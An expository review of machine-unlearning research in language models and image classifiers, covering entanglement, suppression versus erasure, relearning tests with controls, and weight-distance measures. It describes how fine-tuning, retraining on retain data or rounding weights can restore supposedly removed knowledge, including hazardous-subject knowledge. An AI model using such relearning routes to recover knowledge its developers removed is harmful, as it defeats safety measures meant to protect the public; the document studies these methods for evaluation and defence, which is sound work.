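# Why some knowledge can be removed from an AI model cleanly and other knowledge returns

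## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. The demand comes from privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, from copyright disputes, and from worry that models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Retraining the model without the material would remove it, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods that edit the finished model, with uneven results. Some knowledge is removed for good, some returns after a little further training, even on unrelated text, and some cannot be removed without damaging abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

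The usual explanation is that knowledge entangled with a lot of other knowledge is harder to remove. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, call this a long-held intuition and report that nobody before them had tested it directly in a controlled experiment. The explanation also predicts that more entangled knowledge should return faster when training resumes, and that removing it should damage more of the knowledge around it.

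### How a network holds a fact

A language model is a network of numerical weights, from hundreds of millions to many billions of them. Training adjusts these until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. There is no list of facts anywhere inside. Most language models are transformers, which combine attention layers, where information moves between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position by itself. Much of the work on where facts sit has looked at the feed-forward layers, because, as *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out, their arithmetic is almost the same as that of a memory with keys and values. Leaving out some constants, a layer with input x computes

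FF(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each key kᵢ is a vector of weights that responds to some pattern in the input. The function φ turns the match into a strength, and the slot adds its value vᵢ to the output in proportion to that strength. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives a simple example in which the key "Paris" retrieves the value "Eiffel Tower".

The models that Wybitul and colleagues trained on English Wikipedia have 16 layers with 4,096 slots each, about 65,000 in all. Wikipedia holds far more facts than that, so facts have to share slots, and they don't share them at random. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) plotted the keys of a small transformer trained on artificial facts. Prompts whose answer was the same entity had similar keys, while the key for a quite different fact was clearly separate. If entanglement has a mechanical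 basis, similar keys are a good candidate for it.

### Unlearning, ablation and data filtering

An unlearning method works from two collections of examples. The forget set is the material to remove, and the retain set is the material that the model should keep. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training computes a loss on each text,

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next, and it nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the same step on the forget set with the sign reversed, so that the forget text becomes steadily less probable.

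Gradient ascent does nothing to protect the retain set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the method as "notoriously unstable at scale" and prone to degrade unrelated abilities. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gradient ascent at the highest of three learning rates lowered a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.9% to 60.3% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 50.9% on the retain set. Such damage to the retain set is called collateral loss. Adding ordinary training on the retain set kept accuracy there at 63.5%, but accuracy on the forget set then fell only to 68.5%.

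Later methods are designed to remove knowledge with less damage to the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is similar to gradient ascent, but the model collapses more slowly. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It steers one layer's activations towards a random direction on forget examples and keeps them close to their original values on retain examples.

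Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher switches off or alters chosen parts of the network and sees which abilities fail. Its main use is to find out what a part does, but it can also remove unwanted knowledge if that knowledge sits in a few identifiable places. Wybitul and colleagues distinguish where knowledge sits, which they call localisation, from entanglement. A fact might be localised in a single small group of weights and still be entangled, because a hundred other facts depend on the same weights.

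In data filtering, the developer leaves the chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) treat this as the gold standard for resistance to relearning, but they call precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern training data. A developer who decides to filter only after training has to pay for the whole training run again.

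A model trained from scratch without the forget set is also the standard for judging unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define this standard formally in *Position*. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R = D∖F the remainder. Training involves chance, so it produces a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of models trained on R alone, and approximate if the distance between the two, on some stated measure, is below a tolerance τ. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that meet either definition and use other names (suppression, editing, refusal) for methods that only stop a model from answering.

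Usage has not followed them, and the strict definition fits dangerous capabilities badly because "help with weapons" is not a list of documents. Lee and colleagues, for instance, use forget and retain sets as samples of unwanted and wanted abilities, and these samples need not come from the training data. But the retrained reference model still shows what test score to aim for, which is often not zero. If the retain set contains the same information in other words, the retrained model will answer correctly, and so should a properly unlearned one. A model that refuses every question on the subject scores lower and is further from the reference. For the largest models, where retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest using a substitute and stating what it is, such as a smaller-scale retraining or the last version saved before training on the forget set.

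### Suppression and erasure

A model can score low on the forget set because the knowledge has been erased from its weights, or because the knowledge is still there but suppressed, so the model does not express it. The standard test for the difference is relearning, which means training the unlearned model a little further and measuring how many steps, how much data or how much money it takes to bring the knowledge back.

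Xu and colleagues define forgetting as reversible if brief retraining restores roughly the original performance. Forgetting in their gradient-ascent model was clearly reversible by this definition. Retraining raised accuracy on the forget set from 60.3% to 76.9%, two points below its original level, and the model's internal representations had hardly changed in the meantime. However, they retrained on the forget set itself and did not compare the result with a model that had never seen that data, so the figure doesn't separate recovered knowledge from new learning. They also produced irreversible forgetting by making a hundred successive removal requests at a higher learning rate. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 0.0%, and retraining raised it only to 2.1%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 0.0%, and recovered only to 1.8%, so the process had destroyed the model. Xu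 and colleagues therefore count irreversible forgetting as targeted erasure only when the loss stays within the forget set.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated that a model can suppress knowledge without losing it. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model further (fine-tuned it) to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had completely unlearned Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned the language significantly faster. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Matching outputs on the forget set therefore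 cannot by itself establish that knowledge has been erased. The result also held when the skill to remove was multiplication and division.

### Three things called entanglement

Studies use the one word for different properties, and evidence about one of them doesn't carry over automatically to the rest.

Wybitul and colleagues describe the degree to which the forget and retain material share structure in the network, whether in representations, processing pathways or weights. A plainer name for this is forget–retain overlap. It is a property of the particular model, so two networks trained on the same text can differ in it. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, had already proposed a similar idea for image classifiers. Their entanglement score compares how the two sets of images are positioned in the network's internal representation.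 They reasoned that if a forget example and a retain example are close together there, moving the first also moves the second.

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) defines entanglement by the links between facts within one subject. Shah and colleagues build a graph from the source text, joining characters, places or objects that occur together. A question scores higher the more of these entities it names, but each entity's contribution shrinks by a factor of 0.85 for every link separating it from the central ones. All of these links may lie inside the forget set. A tightly connected topic could therefore be quite easy to separate from everything else, and trying to remove one of its facts may usefully damage the others. In their experiments, better-connected facts were more likely than others to survive one unlearning method and less likely to survive another. The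 score also depends on the question's wording as well as on the fact, since they could raise it by replacing a pronoun with a name.

A fact removed from a model may still be derivable from the facts that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the invented example that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If that fact is removed, it still follows from two others, that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier Ross is Camila Flores's husband. The paper calls a removal deep only when the target lies outside the deductive closure of the remaining facts, meaning everything that a given set of inference rules can produce from them. At least one of the two supporting facts must therefore be removed too, but the definition doesn't specify which. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) also requires that the target be impossible to infer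 from retained knowledge. A derivable fact can reappear without any further training, even if a data filter caught every sentence stating it.

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) uses "entangled" more loosely, for facts interwoven in the same passage of training text. It reports that unlearning then tends to remove the target and its neighbours at a similar rate. Entanglement in this sense is a property of documents, though it may well produce forget–retain overlap in the network that learns from them.

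The three predictions follow most directly from forget–retain overlap. For connectedness within a topic, the effects could run in either direction. For derivability, the collateral loss is the extra facts that have to be removed. The first and third predictions are less independent than they sound, because gradient ascent can remove any knowledge if it runs long enough to wreck the model. "Harder to remove" therefore has to mean something like "more damage for the same amount of forgetting". Only speed of return needs a separate measurement.

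A competing explanation is how often the material occurred in training. A model has trained many more times on a fact repeated across thousands of documents, so removing that fact will probably take more steps. Such a fact also tends to appear alongside many other names, which raises its connectedness score, and copies of it are more likely to have been left in the retain set, where ordinary training will restore it. Theory gives no reason to prefer either explanation. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites an analysis of a single memory matrix in which token frequency and the correlation between stored items both affect how much the items interfere with each other. Comparing famous facts with obscure ones is therefore weak evidence about entanglement unless the experimenter controls for frequency, as some experiments on single facts try to do.

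### Two facts in one memory

A memory with only two facts is enough to show where the second and third predictions come from. This example only illustrates them and is not evidence about real models.

Let W be a matrix that returns the right fact for each of two keys, so that Wk₁ = v₁ and Wk₂ = v₂. All four vectors have length 1. The overlap between the keys is c = k₁ · k₂, which is 0 for keys with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. (The textbook way to build such a memory is to add up the products v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ. With overlapping keys that sum gives slightly wrong answers, so assume that training has already corrected them.)

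Now delete fact 1 by subtracting its product:

W′ = W − v₁k₁ᵀ

The first key now returns zero, since W′k₁ = v₁ − v₁ = 0. But the second key returns W′k₂ = v₂ − c·v₁, so deleting fact 1 has also changed the output for fact 2, by −c·v₁.

Suppose that the developer notices the damage and trains the memory on fact 2 alone until the answer is right again. The smallest correction that does this, which is also the one that gradient descent arrives at, is

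W″ = W′ + c·v₁k₂ᵀ

Fact 2 is repaired, but the first key now gives W″k₁ = c·v₁(k₂ · k₁) = c²·v₁. Part of fact 1 has returned, although the training data never contained it, because fact 2 was missing a piece of v₁ and repairing it put that piece back.

When the overlap c between the two facts is 0.1, deleting fact 1 disturbs fact 2 by 10%, and repairing fact 2 brings back 1% of fact 1. When c is 0.8, the deletion disturbs fact 2 by 80%, and the repair brings back 64% of fact 1. The amount that returns is proportional to the square of the overlap, so it is negligible for nearly unrelated facts and large for closely related ones.

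The example makes the entanglement explanation look stronger than it is in one respect. Someone who knows k₂ in advance can subtract fact 1 along only the part of k₁ that k₂ does not share. Fact 2 then stays intact at any overlap short of 1, so no repair is needed and fact 1 does not return. Training on a retain set during unlearning attempts roughly this. It is easy with two keys, but a memory can hold more associations than its keys have dimensions, a case that theoretical work cited in *Muon Learns Facts Better* allows for. The retained keys may then leave no free direction along which to subtract fact 1.

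A memory that only ever held fact 2, W = v₂k₂ᵀ, doesn't change when trained on fact 2, because its answer is already right. Its first key returns c·v₂, which has no v₁ component. So in the toy memory, all of the c² is removed knowledge returning rather than new learning.

### Why relearning needs a control

When an unlearned model improves on the forget set after further training, the improvement may come from knowledge that was still in the weights or from the new training itself. To tell which, researchers need to give the same training, on the same data, to a control model that never had the knowledge.

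In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning can improve a model's accuracy on questions about facts it never learned. They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, and Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU was published. Phi-1.5 therefore could not have known anything about these authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions drawn from TOFU and tested it on others they had held back. Its accuracy rose significantly, which they attributed to accidental patterns in the questions. In a relearning test without a control, the same rise would have looked like proof that unlearning had failed.

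For image classifiers, the effect can be large. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes classifiers retrained without one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They scored 0% on the missing class at first, then 19.6% to 89.4% after an existing relearning test and 1.0% to 39.8% after a second test introduced in that paper. Because the retrained classifiers had not learned the class, none of this accuracy can be returning knowledge. The scores also vary greatly with the test, so a control from one study can't be used to judge another.

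Unlearned models can also recover less of a forgotten class than a model retrained without it. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compares how much of the class reappears in each after 50 training updates. Every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, but less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A developer worried about tampering would welcome the MNIST result, but those models also fail the strict definition of removal because they do not behave like a model that never saw the class.

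The relearning data need matching as well. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that text on the same topic restores removed knowledge better than unrelated text. The sets of text differed in size, so a single pass through each gave the models different numbers of updates. When they equalised the number of updates and took the best score during training, most of the advantage disappeared. On a Harry Potter task, "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about Harry Potter. In their own experiments, the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. Questions phrased like the removed ones but about other people brought back more knowledge than differently phrased questions about the people in the removed ones. A control trained on the same sentences would show how much of such a gain comes from learning the format.

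## Image classifiers: forgotten examples that return unprompted

Image classifiers take little compute to train, so a researcher can retrain one without the forget set and use it as a control, which studies of large language models usually lack. Zhao and colleagues used such controls to study which images are hard to unlearn. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used them to test whether unlearned images come back.

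### A score for forget–retain overlap

The last layer of a classifier chooses a class from the activations of the layer before it. For each image these activations form a vector φ, the image's embedding. The entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues measures how thoroughly the embeddings of the forget set F and the retain set R are mixed:

ES = [ (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} ‖φᵢ − μ_R‖² + (1/|F|) Σ_{j∈F} ‖φⱼ − μ_F‖² ] / [ ½ ( ‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖² ) ]

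Here μ_R and μ_F are the mean embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and μ is the mean over all training images. The numerator adds the average squared distance of retain images from their mean to that of forget images from theirs, so it grows as either set spreads out. The denominator grows as the two means move away from the overall mean, and so from each other. The score is therefore high when the sets are spread out and their means are close together.

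For example, two retain images at (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a mean of (0, 0), and two forget images at (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a mean of (4, 0), so the overall mean is (2, 0). Every point is at distance 1 from the mean of its own set, so the numerator is 1 + 1 = 2. The denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4, and the score is 0.5. Moving the forget images to (1, 1) and (1, −1) brings the two set means four times closer. The numerator is still 2, but the denominator shrinks to ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so the score rises sixteenfold to 8.

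The score can be misleading because its denominator depends only on the means. Suppose four retain images sit at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and a few forget images cluster tightly around (0, 0). The two means coincide, so the score is infinite, even though no forget image is near a retain image.

Zhao and colleagues made their forget sets by training a network on all the images and ranking the images by the distance of their embeddings from the overall mean. The farthest 3,000 became the low-overlap set, and images closer to the mean became the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, the three sets had overlap scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. As a check, they computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and is smaller when two sets are more alike. On CIFAR-10 it fell as expected, from 0.052 at low overlap to 0.028 at high overlap. On CIFAR-100, a similar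 collection with a hundred classes, it fell by less than 0.1%, so those sets may differ in overlap much less than their scores suggest.

### How the unlearning methods fared

To grade the results, Zhao and colleagues defined a tug-of-war score,

ToW = (1 − |Δ_F|)(1 − |Δ_R|)(1 − |Δ_T|)

where each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference model, on the forget set, the retain set and a separate test set. A perfect match gives 1. Forgetting too much lowers the score just as forgetting too little does.

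The table gives tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10 for forget sets chosen by overlap and for others chosen by memorisation. Among the methods compared, L1-sparse trains on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero. NegGrad is gradient ascent, and NegGrad+ adds ordinary training on the retain set. SCRUB trains the model to keep its original outputs on retain images and depart from them on forget images. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set. Random labelling trains the model on forget images with random labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images.

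| Method | Overlap: low | medium | high | Memorisation: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| L1-sparse | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| NegGrad | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
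| SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Random labelling | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Every method did worse at high overlap than at low overlap. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred classes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that overlap makes unlearning harder.

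The top row of the table complicates this conclusion, because a model that has unlearned nothing also scores lower at high overlap. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set drops from 95.1% to 77.3%, which leaves a bigger gap to close. On Tiny-ImageNet, the score for doing nothing falls from 0.92 to 0.38. So the high-overlap images are more memorised, meaning that a network struggles to classify them unless it has trained on them.

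The CIFAR-10 figures roughly separate the two factors. Between the low and medium sets, the overlap score more than triples while average memorisation rises only from 0.08 to 0.13. Most methods lose 0.04 or less, and only SalUn and random labelling lose more than 0.1. Between the medium and high sets, where most of the large drops occur, the overlap score rises by half and memorisation nearly triples, to 0.39. All the sets came from one trained network, so only the data varied. Wybitul and colleagues later applied the score to language models in which the data stayed fixed and the overlap varied.

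Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling methods suffer because teaching the model a wrong class for one image also changes how it classifies nearby retain images. Their CIFAR-10 results for SalUn don't fit this explanation, since its accuracy on the retain set was 91.4% at low overlap and 99.97% at high overlap. SalUn scored badly at high overlap because it forgot too much, with an accuracy of 40.7% on the forget set against 77.3% for the retrained model. The explanation fits the Tiny-ImageNet results better. With the same network design, SalUn's retain accuracy fell from 99.98% to 82.4% as overlap rose, and NegGrad's fell from 98.9% to 80.4%. NegGrad+ stayed at 99.98% throughout, so training on the retain set could prevent nearly all of this loss.

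An average over tens of thousands of retain images can also hide damage to a few of them. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows mathematically, for gradient ascent in linear regression, that the damage concentrates near the deleted example. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), removing the "aquarium fish" class from a CIFAR-100 classifier with SalUn and several other methods noticeably lowered accuracy on the retained classes, most of all on the four other kinds of fish. This is the pattern expected from forget–retain overlap.

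### Memorisation

An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model predicts its label when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when only that image is left out. An ordinary photograph of a frog scores near 0. A frog labelled "truck" scores near 1, because a model would predict that label only if it had been trained on that image.

Zhao and colleagues made three more forget sets from the images with the lowest memorisation scores, those nearest 0.5 and those with the highest. Memorisation had a larger effect than overlap, as the right half of the table shows. Overlap can't explain this effect, since the most memorised CIFAR-10 images had the lowest entanglement score of the three groups and were still the hardest for most methods to forget. Memorisation may, however, explain much of the overlap result.

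SalUn and random labelling, by contrast, did best on highly memorised images. The retrained model gets only 23.4% of those right, so a method that forgets aggressively comes close to matching it. The retrained model gets 99.7% of barely memorised images right, so the same method forgets too much there. Zhao and colleagues therefore split a mixed forget set into thirds by memorisation. They left the least memorised third alone, fine-tuned on the retain set for the middle third and used SalUn for the most memorised third. This scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.849 for the best of four methods applied to the whole set.

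*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports the opposite, that more memorised data is easier to unlearn. One of its experiments used only 50 samples, but the disagreement probably has more to do with how the two papers measure unlearning. The 2026 paper measures how fast the loss on the forget set rises, while Zhao and colleagues measure how close the model gets to a retrained one. The figures from Zhao and colleagues fit both conclusions. NegGrad+ lowered accuracy much more on the most memorised images, to 48.4%, than on the least memorised, to 98.3%. But the targets were 23.4% and 99.7%, so accuracy on the most memorised images was still further from its target.

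### Recovery from the retain set alone

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and then unlearned 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane photographs. They chose atypical photographs because a model retrained without typical ones still classifies them correctly, which leaves no lost accuracy to recover. A model retrained without the atypical ones classified just under 50% of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level, so they had worked as measured by accuracy on the forget set. These methods included SCRUB, random labelling and circuit breakers, which change the network's internal representations of the examples to be forgotten.

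Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each unlearned model for ten more passes over the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. For the methods just named, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model's accuracy on them did not change after the same additional training.

Since the same training did not help the retrained model, the control, the extra 50 points must come from something the original training left in the weights and unlearning did not remove. Unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge, and ordinary training on other images was enough to bring it back. The same thing happened when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes.

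A common privacy test, the membership-inference attack, had not detected this. The attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. A simple version was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained one, compared with 50% for guessing.

Less of the forgotten knowledge came back when Siddiqui and colleagues did the extra training on test photographs that the network had never seen, instead of on the retain set. Training on familiar images may pull the network back towards its original state, much as repairing the retained fact in the two-fact memory restored part of the deleted one. But the researchers didn't measure overlap, so the experiment can't show that overlap caused the return.

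The size of the effect also varied. On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, SCRUB had forgotten less at first, and its accuracy on the forget set rose only from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment once, arguing that the differences were too large for repetition to matter. That argument is reasonable for a 50-point jump but less so for the roughly eight-point rise on Imagenette.

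### How far the weights moved

Every method in the aeroplane experiment had the same images to remove, yet the amount that returned differed widely. The images can't account for that difference, so something about the methods must. Siddiqui and colleagues looked at where each method had left the weights, using two measures. If θ₀ is the list of all weights in the original model and θᵤ the list in the unlearned one, their distance is

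‖θᵤ − θ₀‖₂ = √ Σᵢ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

SCRUB, circuit breakers and random labelling moved the weights only a little, and their forgotten images returned almost completely. L1-sparse moved the weights further and resisted this return better, as did a method called catastrophic forgetting, which trains on the retain set while shrinking all the weights.

The other measure, linear mode connectivity, concerns the straight line between the two models,

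θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθᵤ, for α from 0 to 1

Each point on the line is a complete, testable network. The two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole line. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) defines a barrier as any point where the loss rises above the straight-line average of its values at the two ends. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along the line and found a barrier between the original model and the retrained one, and also between the original and the models produced by the more resistant methods. They found none for SCRUB. Its unlearned model was still in the same low-loss region as the original, so no barrier stopped further training from moving it back toward the original.

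Siddiqui and colleagues also tested the idea by intervention. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. With this method, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose from 45.8% after unlearning to 58.6% after the extra training. With catastrophic forgetting, it rose from 41.8% to 66.1%. A third method created a large barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well than weight distortion. The researchers therefore consider distance the more reliable predictor, although the barrier method resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100.

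The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. After unlearning, weight distortion scored about 86%, compared with about 94% for a barely altered network. Adding noise and then training on the retain set is also partway to retraining from scratch, which may be why it works. Still, the comparison shows that how fast knowledge returns depends partly on the unlearning method. A study comparing how fast two topics return therefore has to use the same method on both, and preferably check that it moved the weights equally far.

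### From images to language models

Like the bilingual model that had seemed to unlearn Korean, the aeroplane classifiers matched their reference model on the forget set and still held what they were supposed to lose. The same failure could occur in language models, but the size of the effect may not carry over. A classifier that forgets an odd aeroplane loses one label and can still recognise aeroplanes in general. A fact in a language model can be widely repeated or derivable from other facts, and it may show up under one phrasing of a question but not another. Siddiqui and colleagues chose images to avoid these difficulties.

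They also found that rounding the weights to fewer bits, which can bring back unlearned knowledge in language models, did not bring it back in their classifiers. They suspect that unlearning changes each weight of a very large model so slightly that rounding cancels the change.

In language models, evidence is mixed on whether the distance unlearning moves the weights predicts how much knowledge returns. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that moved the weights further than two alternatives did and resisted relearning better. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 unlearned language models and found only a weak rank correlation, −0.36, between distance and the amount of knowledge that returned. When they excluded the models made by their own method, the correlation was −0.10. In a model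 with a billion weights, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but more than three times as much knowledge returned after RMU as after NPO.

Chen and colleagues predicted return much better with a score based on which weights had changed. The score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Its correlation with return was −0.78, or −0.74 when their own method was excluded. Their explanation is that training changes a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight, so further training on retain text can't undo changes to weights that only the forget text uses. By the same reasoning, if the two sets use mostly the same weights, even a method that targets the right ones would make little lasting change.

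## Single facts: rare, common and derivable

If entanglement explains why some removals fail, an isolated fact should be easy to remove. A stranger's birthday, for example, has few links to anything else, no other fact implies it, and few retained facts should depend on the weights that store it. Most real facts are less isolated, and they also vary in how often they appear in the training text. Well-connected facts tend to appear more often, so an experiment has to separate the effect of connectedness from the effect of frequency.

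### Frequency without extra links

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) used invented people to separate how often a person appears in the training data from how much that person has in common with others. The researchers generated 10,000 biographies, drawing each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city at random from lists, and trained four small GPT-2 models on them from scratch. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest, each time in different wording. Because the attributes were random, these frequent people had no more in common with everyone else than the rare people did.

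The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, using only question-answer pairs. They tested the result by asking the question directly and by giving the model the opening of a biography and letting it complete the sentence.

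In the smallest model, gradient ascent on employers pushed the question score below 20% for both frequent and rare people. On the biography test, however, completion accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people, which means the model still held more of the knowledge it had stopped giving in answers. Facts about frequent people were also harder to unlearn in the three larger models and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Under gradient ascent, larger models kept more of the biography knowledge while losing the answers. Training the model to reply "I don't know" removed even less knowledge, since completion accuracy never fell below 98% for either group.

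Much of the drop in question answering happened because unlearning made the model worse at answering questions in general. For people outside both the forget and retain sets, the question score fell by 25%, while the completion score fell by only 10%.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose training text is public, so they could count how often the two halves of a fact occurred within 200 tokens of each other. The median count was about 1.7 million for the frequent group of capital cities and 4,897 for the rare group. For books and their authors, the medians were 21,362 and 124. In one test, they scored the model's generated answers to rephrased questions. In the other, they showed the model a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

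For the same loss of general ability, scores on rare facts fell further on both tests. For frequent facts, the score on generated answers either fell less, or fell while the true/false score stayed above 99%. In the second case, a developer who read only the generated answers would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Measures of collateral loss also disagreed. Answers to ordinary questions got worse as unlearning went on, but results on two standard benchmarks scored by probability hardly changed.

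The OLMo result can't separate the effect of frequency from that of entanglement, because China and Beijing appear together in text about far more subjects than Aruba and Oranjestad do. The biography results show that frequency alone makes a fact harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues did not vary the number of links, so these results don't show how much entanglement adds.

### Facts that cannot teach one another

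A biography test finds leftover knowledge only if the researcher thinks of the right prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted a test that depends less on guessing the prompt, and they began by defining erasure. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had dated from 1949 and that the training text had said so. If unlearning erases the date, the final weights should show no predictable difference between the two cases. With Y for the true answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

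I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger approximated it by retraining. They collected facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model can now answer the held-back questions, it can't have inferred the answers from the other facts, so they must have remained in its weights and unlearning had only suppressed them.

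They applied the test to Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, after unlearning by gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, by RMU, or by training on wrong answers. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and questions about hazardous subjects. They retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 that were held back. In every case, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Accuracy on the held-back dates was still high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on retained questions down to 25%, the level of guessing.

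Deeb and Roger got different results with a fourth set of facts, invented names and birth years that they fine-tuned the model on before unlearning. For this set they also had a control, a model that had never seen these facts, and the same retraining raised its accuracy to 31.2% at most. Retraining recovered most of the birth years after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. Because that rate is a fraction of the original model's accuracy, the models unlearned with those two methods must also have scored below 35%, close to the control's accuracy.

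So the isolated facts were the easiest to remove with two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect this is because fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easy to reverse, rather than because the facts were isolated. The birthdays differed from the historical dates in both isolation and how the model learned them, and probably in frequency too, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. It does suggest caution about benchmarks that fine-tune invented facts into a model and then remove them.

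Failure to recover a fact is also weaker evidence than success, because the fact may still be in the model. If unlearning hid each birthday in a different way, retraining on some would leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by training the birthdays into the first half of the network's layers, then unlearning them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge certainly remained. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on part of the set raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Retraining did reveal the hidden knowledge in this case, but they note that it might miss knowledge hidden in a more natural way.

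### A shared block, and the text that lifts it

The facts in this test are unrelated, so it is odd that retraining on some of them restores the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism that blocks the whole forget set, and that retraining on any part of the set disables the block for all of it. On this account, the facts return together because one procedure removed them together, so their return is not evidence that they are entangled.

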